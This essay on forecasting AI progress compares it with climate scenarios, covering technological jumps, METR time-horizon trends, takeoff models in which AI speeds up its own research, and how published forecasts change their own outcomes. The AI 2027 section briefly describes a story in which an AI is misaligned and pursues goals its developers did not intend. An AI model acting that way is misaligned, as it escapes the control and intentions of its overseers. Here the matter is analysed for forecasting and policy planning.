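Researchers at AI Impacts collected suggestions of sudden progress, looked for historical data on each, and measured the jump at every data point in years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Of the 38 trends they covered, in 21 areas, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had a robust jump of at least a century. Ten events caused all the robust jumps of that size. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a jump of roughly 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive.

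The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They call it a loose upper bound. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%. The old data are also unreliable. Grace expects many small errors, but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

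Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the current wave of AI in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and chess programs never got much more than four years ahead of theirs. This is only weakly reassuring, because a ten-year jump in a fast trend would take a very large advance, and the image-recognition data began only two years before AlexNet.

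The study is more useful for explaining how jumps happen. Often, one measure improves gradually until it crosses a threshold, which makes another measure jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that record-breaking ocean liners didn't average until 1909. But no plane had the range to cross the Atlantic without a stop until 1919, and by then planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The Atlantic speed record therefore jumped in a single day, after sixteen years of gradual improvement in planes. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace argues that people could have predicted it by following the progress of rockets.

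Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the growth rate. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue rather than return to the old trend.

### How climate researchers handle jumps

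ScenarioMIP leaves most jumps out. It extends the scenarios beyond 2100, as far as 2500, using simple rules designed to avoid large discontinuities. Van Vuuren and colleagues also smooth out volcanic eruptions. Nobody can predict when a big eruption will suddenly cool the planet, so in the scenarios volcanic haze rises in a straight line until 2033 and then stays at its 1850–2021 average. This makes sense for volcanoes because the cooling from one eruption fades within a few years, but the effects of an AI breakthrough last because other companies copy it and build on it.

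The IPCC covers sudden physical changes in low-likelihood, high-impact storylines, which describe how an unlikely but very damaging outcome could come about and are kept separate from the main range of projections. In its 2021 assessment, the likely rise in sea level by 2100 under the extreme SSP5-8.5 scenario was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists poorly understand how ice sheets collapse. A planner can rely on the main range for a beach car park but also needs the storyline for a coastal nuclear power station.

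This arrangement covers physics, but in the social half of climate work, projections of gradual change have been badly wrong. Solar power is the best-known case. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, whereas actual growth up to 2016 was about 40% a year.

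Integrated assessment models did no better on cost. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year leaves 77% of the original cost, while a fall of 15% leaves 20%. Many modellers had set limits on how fast solar could spread and how cheap it could get. Panels get cheaper as factories produce more of them, so a model that limits sales also limits the fall in price, and the high price then seems to justify the low sales.

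By the definition above, solar power hardly jumped at all. Its capacity had already been growing by nearly 40% a year since 2000, and modellers expected a slowdown that didn't come. So a scenario with a gentle growth curve can be wrong even when actual growth is smooth. Climate researchers have since adjusted their scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite cheap renewables as one reason why the emissions in SSP5-8.5 are no longer plausible, and the story behind their new High scenario includes the possibility that costs stop falling, for example because materials run short. They also acknowledge that the future could fall outside the full range of their scenarios. AI scenarios that adopt similarly gentle curves have the same known weakness.

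### Does AI advance by jumps?

The longest-running evidence is METR's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives the earlier pace in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

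| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's report of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

Growth has sped up a great deal without an obvious jump. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might bring the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. Those runs took place, and progress was somewhat faster than before, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

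Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Several of them clearly accelerated around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers train these models largely on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere. Book production in Western Europe sped up in a comparable way after the printing press arrived. AI Impacts found no clear jump in output at that point, but production then doubled every 43 years instead of every 104.

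The early 2026 analysis *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

Scaling laws are another reason to expect smooth progress. They relate the size of a training run to a model's average error at predicting text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that

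error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. The pattern held over a range of more than a millionfold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, count this regularity among the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value.

But people care about what a model can do, and the scaling laws don't predict that directly. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Gradual improvement in the steps takes the proof from nearly impossible to routine, much as gradual improvement in planes produced a sudden record over the Atlantic.

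A jump like this may have happened in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November, and in early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A count of famous problems solved by AI would have been flat and then risen sharply, though METR's trend has no break of that size.

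The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought forward his forecast for superintelligence. He had put it at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Even forecasters who follow the time horizon closely get surprised. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January guess that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12, and by early March the guess felt much too low. At the old pace of roughly one doubling every seven months, going from 5 to 12 hours would have taken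 about nine months, so the new model was around half a year ahead of the trend. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which allows for anything from no jump to one of about two years. METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's guess, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

Part of the trouble is how progress is measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than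 raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The chart can show a burst of progress simply because AI has reached a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

Progress also looks slower outside well-defined tasks. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert ECI scores into time horizons and had no equivalent data from Anthropic, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large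 gap.

AI's measured capabilities have mostly grown fast and at an increasing rate, so the premise that AI advances by jumps is only partly right. The sudden changes have come mainly in what people can do with AI once it passes some threshold, and those changes are often what a government needs to plan for.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, and this source of sudden change has no close parallel in emissions. Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own improvement this way. Solar power has a weaker feedback loop, in which lower prices increase sales and higher sales lower prices further, but people have to design each new panel.

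How fast a takeoff would be depends on two growth rates. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time AI's capability doubles, it can get more research done, but the next doubling also needs more research, because the easy ideas have gone. So

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × growth in research needed ÷ growth in research done

The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months.

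| Research needed grows by a factor of | Research done grows by a factor of | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 40 months |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.6 | 1.41 | 12, 13.6, 15.4, 17.4, 19.7 | 78 months |

With factors of 1.6 and 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and an infinite series of doublings would finish within 60 months. Real growth would hit a limit before then. The hyperbola for ships reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The factor of 1.41 applies if experiments matter as much as researchers. Doubling the researchers then adds only 41% to the work done, because they share the same chips, and progress slows.

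People who expect a rapid takeoff think something like the 40-month case is realistic, or that the first doubling will take much less than a year. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and *AI 2027* turns that idea into a story with specific dates. A company can copy an AI researcher thousands of times and run the copies day and night. Better software also doesn't require a new factory, so there is no obvious reason for a delay between one improvement and the next.

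On the gradual view, the feedback is real but doesn't cause a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. Companies would already be using the weaker one, so the acceleration would be spread over years and easy to see. He still expected fast growth, with the world economy doubling within four years at some point before it first doubles within one. Doubling now takes more than twenty years.

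Others expect bottlenecks. If AI made 80% of the research process instant and the other 20% took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. That 20% might be time spent waiting for long training runs, scarce chips, or decisions that people insist on making. Weak judgement in AI systems could also be a bottleneck, because choices about what to work on are hard to check, which makes good judgement hard to train.

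The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

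Even the published part doesn't settle whether there was a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and suggested that a substantial jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. With so few data points, this pattern is hard to distinguish from a smooth acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that extra research labour hardly helps without extra chips, but a shortage of chips could still start to matter later, and Davidson always considered this the most plausible kind of bottleneck. In the example where AI can't speed up 20% of the work, a company would reach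 a twofold speed-up without noticing the fivefold limit. Anthropic's spending on computing power has also been rising steeply, so its record can't show how far AI researchers would get with a fixed number of chips.

### Extreme cases and the middle path

The IPCC's practice of giving extreme cases their own storylines carries over well to AI. The Government Office for Science already does this with its "Take-Off" scenario, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work by 2030. The Office also allows for the real future to start in one scenario and move into another, which suits a technology that may change pace. Such storylines are more useful with signs to watch for. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They propose that planners reconsider their assumptions if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects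 on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

The label "low-likelihood" should not carry over to AI, though. The IPCC can use physics and the climates of the distant past to judge that an early collapse of the ice sheets is unlikely. Nobody has comparable grounds for calling an AI takeoff unlikely, and the evidence from Anthropic makes that judgment harder to justify.

Treating the middle path as the safe one to plan for is a mistake, and a more dangerous one in AI than in climate, because the feedback in AI research tends to push outcomes apart. Even for emissions, van Vuuren and colleagues warn that nobody should read their Medium scenario as the most likely. Suppose the time horizon will double either every three months or, if bottlenecks slow progress, once a year. After two years it will have grown 256-fold or fourfold. The path halfway between them, counted in doublings,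 gives 32-fold growth. A ministry that planned for that path would be badly underprepared if growth were fast, and would have spent heavily on the wrong problem if it were slow.

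## How a published scenario can change its own outcome

Reflexivity is the effect that a published forecast or scenario has on the outcome it describes, through the people or systems that read it. For example, AI may develop more slowly than a fast-takeoff scenario described if officials read the scenario and restrict the largest training runs, or faster if a rival government reads it and doubles its spending. Climate methods are based on the assumption that this effect is small.

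### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" with a story about an invented bank (Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*). The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its debts. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails within two days.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than everyday use because the prediction must be false at first and then cause the behaviour that makes it true. If a false rumour that a bank is insolvent causes a run and the bank fails, anyone who spread the rumour can point to the failure as proof, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton thought wars could start the same way, when two nations both believe war is inevitable and arm against each other.

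In a footnote, Merton also defined the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. Most researchers now call this a self-defeating prediction. For example, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

Neither effect occurs in astronomy because, as Merton pointed out, predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. Publishing a climate scenario doesn't change how much warming a given amount of CO2 causes, but it may change how much CO2 people emit. Most of what an AI scenario describes depends on people's decisions, which publishing the scenario could change.

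A self-fulfilling forecast can make a poor forecaster look good. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the effect with a simple formula:

probability after publication = α × published probability + (1 − α) × probability before publication

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success, α is 0.8, and a forecaster publishes a forecast of 90%. The chance rises to 82%. The forecast was 40 points too high when published, but anyone who checks it against results will find an error of only 8 points.

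The same work also models forecasts that push the outcome towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. By its formula, if a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 64%.

### Finding a number that stays true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to any forecast with enough authority. Two 1954 papers disputed this. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections, in which a forecast can attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. They asked whether a forecaster could predict how people would react and adjust the published forecast so that it came true.

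Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability f that a company will complete a risky project by a certain date. Let g(f) be the true probability once people have read the forecast. The likelier the project seems, the harder regulators and customers resist it:

g(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f

If the forecaster publishes nothing, the probability is 0.6. Publishing 0.6 reduces it to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a forecast that was accurate in private is twice too high in public. An accurate public forecast has to satisfy f = g(f):

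f = 0.6 − 0.5f, so f = 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4

If the forecaster publishes 0.4, readers' reactions bring the true probability to exactly 0.4. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

A forecaster who doesn't know g may still find the fixed point by trial and error. Suppose the forecaster learns the new true probability after each forecast and publishes it as the next forecast. The forecasts run 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle at 0.4.

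This works only if readers don't react too strongly. Suppose g(f) = 1 − 1.5f, or zero where that would be negative. The accurate forecast is still 0.4, but a forecaster who starts at 0.5 then publishes 0.25, 0.625 and 0.0625, and eventually alternates between 0 and 1.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", a field that Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. A system that predicts which videos people will like also affects which videos they see, so it changes the data engineers use to train the next version. Retraining the system is like revising the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that retraining settles down under certain conditions, including that the data don't respond too strongly to the system. The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor with each retraining, like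 the halving in the example.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome g(f) is a continuous function of the forecast f, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The proof can be drawn in a square with f along the bottom and g(f) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, where g(f) equals f. The curve of g starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

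Knowing that an accurate forecast exists is much easier than finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in *The Predictability of Social Events* has to know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. If readers in the first example react only half as strongly as the forecaster expects, g(f) is 0.6 − 0.25f. Publishing 0.4 then makes the true probability 0.5, and the accurate forecast would have been 0.48.

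Later economists disagreed about how widely the result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still argued that most self-defeating predictions about society have at least one correct version.

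### One decisive reader

Now suppose that only one reader matters, a government that will stop the project if the published probability is at least 0.5. The true probability is 0.1 if the forecaster publishes at least 0.5, and 0.7 otherwise.

No number the forecaster publishes will be accurate. If the forecaster publishes 0.7, the government stops the project and the probability falls to 0.1. If the forecaster then publishes 0.1, the government lets the project continue and the probability returns to 0.7. Further revisions would alternate between these two numbers forever. The government stops the project if the published number is 0.5 or higher, so the forecaster's smallest possible error comes from publishing a number just under 0.5, which is still about 20 points too low.

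With many small readers, the problem nearly disappears. If 100 investors replace the government, each withdrawing at a different published probability and each lowering the project's chance by 0.006, their total effect is the same, but g falls in 100 small steps instead of one large drop. With enough small readers, g is practically a smooth curve and has to meet the diagonal.

With five equally important readers, the answer depends on where their thresholds lie:

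| Readers | Effect of each | Thresholds | Accurate forecast | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | none | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.006 | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | exact or very nearly | at most 0.003 |

Having many people doesn't help if they all react at the same point. If all 100 investors withdraw at 50%, they have the same effect as one government. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think continuous reactions are rare in society. If they are right, the 1954 proof would seldom apply.

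People who copy each other cause a different problem. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes a published forecast, it can come true even if nobody could have predicted the outcome in private.

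When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published risk is below 50%, and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate. Depositors would much prefer 5%, but a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose it over 95%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning, which means predicting well under current conditions, from steering, which means changing the conditions so that the prediction is accurate.

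One way for a forecaster to stay accurate, even with a decisive reader, is to admit uncertainty about the threshold. If the government is equally likely to act at any point between 0.4 and 0.6, the forecaster's estimate of the probability falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.1 as the published forecast rises over that range, and a forecast of 0.475 is accurate. But the government presumably knows its own threshold, so it can work out that the true probability is either 0.7 or 0.1, which makes the forecast least informative to the reader who matters most.

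Another solution is to randomise. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who picks at random among several predictions can be right on average, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in how people react. In the government example, the forecaster could publish 0.49 about 66% of the time and 0.50 otherwise. The average forecast would be about 49%, and about 49% of the projects would succeed. But each forecast would be wrong by either 21 or 40 percentage points.

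The forecaster also needs many similar cases to learn from. In Perdomo's result, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error requires four times as many. A hospital predicting heart disease may have enough cases, but a forecaster can't observe hundreds of AI takeoffs.

Accuracy also isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Perdomo shows that forecasts can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in them. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success if the published forecast is 50%, but always succeeds if the forecast is 100% because its backers then commit more firmly. Either forecast would be accurate, but the 50% forecast would be useless for planning.

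### How a low-emission pathway influenced climate policy

Readers can react to a scenario even though it is published without a probability. Perhaps the best-known climate example concerns bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). BECCS involves growing plants, which take CO2 from the air, then burning them for energy and burying the CO2 captured from the chimney. If it works, it produces energy while removing CO2 from the atmosphere.

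*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) became part of climate policy. In 2007, experts met to plan what became the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). They disagreed over whether radiative forcing in the lowest pathway should reach 2.6 or 2.9 watts per square metre in 2100. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, so it was hard to call that pathway representative. But several scientists argued that leaving it out would also be a political choice, because researchers and governments would then never examine that future. The European Union was also interested in a very low pathway.

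The modellers who had produced the 2.6 pathway meant it to explore what could happen, and seriously doubted whether it was technically feasible. A special committee checked its assumptions and calculations. Meanwhile, two European modelling teams and two other groups each produced a 2.6 pathway, which satisfied the committee that the result was reproducible. All four pathways relied heavily on BECCS. The committee warned that the necessary technology and institutions would be very hard to put in place, but recommended the pathway, which became RCP2.6.

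Reproducing a result in other models shows that it doesn't depend on one team's program, but not that anyone could build the technology, which in 2018 was still largely untested at the necessary scale.

The way integrated assessment models calculate costs favours BECCS. A model that minimises the cost of meeting a climate target will use BECCS once the price of emitting CO2 is high enough. The timing also depends on the discount rate, which is how much the model reduces future costs for each year of delay. At 5% a year, removing a tonne of CO2 for $200 in 45 years counts as about $22 today, so cutting a tonne now for $50 looks more expensive.

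In its 2014 assessment, the IPCC included BECCS as an option for keeping warming below 2 °C. In 2015, governments agreed in Paris to keep it "well below" that level. *Exploring Narratives on Negative Emissions Technologies in the Post-Paris Era* recounts that by 2018, every IPCC pathway that limited warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot included removing CO2 from the air, by BECCS or other means. The total removed over the century ranged from 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes, or about 2 to 23 years of global emissions at the 2026 rate.

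Beck and Mahony argue that such pathways have a "world-making" power. RCP2.6 seemed to show that the 2 °C limit was still achievable, which helped governments justify the Paris goal. Once they had adopted the goal, large-scale CO2 removal seemed necessary to meet it. A modelling exercise had become a policy option, and governments could discuss exceeding the limit and returning below it later. RCP2.6 began as an exploratory scenario, but policymakers came to use it as a normative one, which describes a future to aim for and how to get there.

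Modellers and their defenders can reasonably reply that the modellers stated their assumptions openly. Beck and Mahony accept that model-builders know their models' weaknesses and try to explain them, but add that the warnings often don't reach users. Leaving out CO2 removal would also have influenced policy, by making the 2 °C limit look hopeless or much more expensive. The IPCC has since tried to make the assumptions easier to see, and Van Vuuren and colleagues accounted for limits on how fast CO2 removal can grow when they designed the current low scenarios.

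It is also hard to tell how much RCP2.6 influenced governments. They had already accepted a 2 °C limit at the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, and European interest in a low pathway predated RCP2.6. Policy and the pathway therefore influenced each other, and nobody can observe what governments would have agreed in Paris without the pathway.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If RCP2.6 encouraged governments to set a stricter goal and work towards it, it was partly self-fulfilling. But critics of CO2 removal see a moral hazard, in which the promise of removing CO2 later becomes an excuse to cut emissions less now. If they are right, the pathway made the low emissions it described less likely. Both effects could be real if the pathway led governments to set stricter goals but do less to meet them.

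Publishing high-emissions scenarios may also have made them less likely to come true. Van Vuuren and colleagues list the emergence of climate policy as one reason the emissions in SSP5-8.5 are no longer plausible. If alarming projections helped bring about that policy, they were partly self-defeating, and their failure to come true doesn't show that publishing them was a mistake.

### Moore's law

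Forecasts have influenced the computer industry even more directly. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised the period to two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law.

Moore's law began as an observation, but companies came to plan around it. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Making a better chip requires new machines, materials and designs, which come from different companies, and a shared date helps them all be ready at the same time. Any company that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule has a strong reason to keep up. In 1996 Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

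Unlike the rumour about Merton's bank, Moore's forecast wasn't false to begin with. It helped companies to coordinate on a pace that physics and their budgets allowed. If Moore had predicted a doubling every week, the industry could not have achieved it, however many people believed him.

Anyone who extends a trend can mistake decades of steady growth for a law of nature, when part of the steadiness may come from companies' decision to plan by the trend. If they stopped, for example because each new generation of chips had become too expensive, the trend could break despite its excellent record.

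### What conditional scenarios solve

The usual remedy for reflexivity is to state what the scenario assumes about its readers. In the example with one decisive government, the forecaster can give two accurate conditional probabilities, even though no single probability would be accurate. The project has a 70% chance of success if the government leaves it alone and a 10% chance if the government steps in. Both remain true whatever the forecaster publishes, because the government's reaction only determines which one applies.

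When the SSPs leave out climate policy, a government that reads one and then taxes carbon hasn't proved it wrong, because the scenario described a world without such a tax. The British Government Office for Science likewise assumes no UK government intervention in its AI scenarios.

ScenarioMIP's assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy is similar but concerns a different feedback. Floods and failed harvests would affect the economy even if nobody had ever read a climate scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave such damage out partly because integrated assessment models cover only some kinds of it, so including it would give a partial and rather arbitrary result. In the standard scenarios, the damage that impact researchers estimate therefore never affects the economy or its emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge a growing demand for scenarios that include the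 whole loop and encourage modellers to develop them.

AI scenario writers have no equivalent of an impact model to work out how readers will respond. A tabletop exercise could partly substitute for one if the players read a draft of the scenario first and the organisers then checked whether the players still behaved as it describes.

A condition also rules out reactions only from the readers it covers. The British scenarios are public, so American companies, Chinese officials and investors can read them as well. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 60% chance that a project will succeed if Britain does nothing, and readers abroad react as in the first example, with g(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f. The true probability falls to 30%, so the forecast is wrong even though Britain has done nothing.

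This limitation of the British set is more serious for some factors than for others. The UK government has a lot of influence over how British hospitals adopt AI and what happens to British workers who lose their jobs. It has much less over the capability of the leading systems, most of which American and Chinese companies build. On capability, the set leaves out the response of the UK government, for which it was written, but includes the responses of the readers who could do most to change the outcome.

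Readers whose actions are part of a scenario's condition and other readers may also respond to each other. If Britain tightened its rules, a developer might move its research abroad, or another government might copy the rules. A ministry that adds a new policy to a scenario but leaves everyone else's behaviour as written would miss these responses. Leaving others' behaviour unchanged is safer in climate work when the policy is a small country's, because other countries' emissions depend only weakly on it.

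Writers could instead assume that no reader reacts at all. That would remove reflexivity completely, but the scenario would no longer describe the real world once anyone important acted on it. It would also be nearly impossible to check. If a forecaster warns of a 70% chance of disaster unless governments act, and they act and no disaster follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right or badly exaggerated.

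Writing a separate scenario for every possible reaction would soon become unmanageable. If five leading developers and two governments each either act or don't, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, whereas ScenarioMIP has seven scenarios. It is more practical to write separate branches for the one or two readers whose decisions could cause a jump, and to estimate the combined reaction of the many smaller ones, which is more likely to be smooth. To do that, writers need to know who reads their scenarios and which readers can act on them.

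## Who reads AI scenarios, and what they have done

Several people who could act on an AI scenario have read one. Showing that a scenario changed what any of them did is much harder, so this section uses three grades of evidence. A scenario counts as "read" if a person with real influence over AI reports having read it, and as "discussed" if such people, or their critics and advisers, argue about it in public. It counts as "acted on" only if a decision followed and a statement or document links the two. A decision that matches the scenario's advice isn't enough, because people who follow the same news often reach the same conclusion on their own.

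### AI 2027 and the vice president

Within weeks of the release of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the scenario's webpage and 166,000 viewers of one podcast interview. Team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. Rodriguez and Cox later wrote that millions had read the scenario. Some visitors may have left the webpage after one paragraph, so these figures probably overstate how many people finished it.

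Its most powerful known reader is JD Vance, the US vice president, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on during an American pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

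Critics took that answer as a sign that the scenario had encouraged a race. Much of the plot is a contest between an American company and a Chinese one. The Chinese AI is always misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, while the American AI may still turn out well, so making AI safe can look like the same task as making sure America wins. Others considered the answer a success because the vice president didn't rule out a pause, even though officials in Washington had treated China as the main rival in technology for years before *AI 2027* appeared.

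Both sides could be right, because a reader can learn two things from the scenario that pull in opposite directions. Suppose a government values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both pause, 7 if it races alone, 4 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. It expects the rival to pause with probability q. Pausing is then the better choice if

10q > 7q + 4(1 − q), which means q > 4/7, or about 57%

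A government that puts q at 70% would pause. If it concludes from the scenario that its rival is determined to race, and lowers q to 50%, it will race too. Vance's answer concerned only what the rival would do. But the government may also conclude that a race between the two would end in disaster. If that lowers the value of the outcome in which both race from 4 to 1, the threshold for pausing falls to 25%, and a government that puts q at 50% would still pause.

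The AI Futures Project tried to prevent readers from taking its story, *AI 2027*, as advice. The introduction gives predictive accuracy as the goal and denies that the story is a "recommendation or exhortation". A footnote adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that the project is not doing this.

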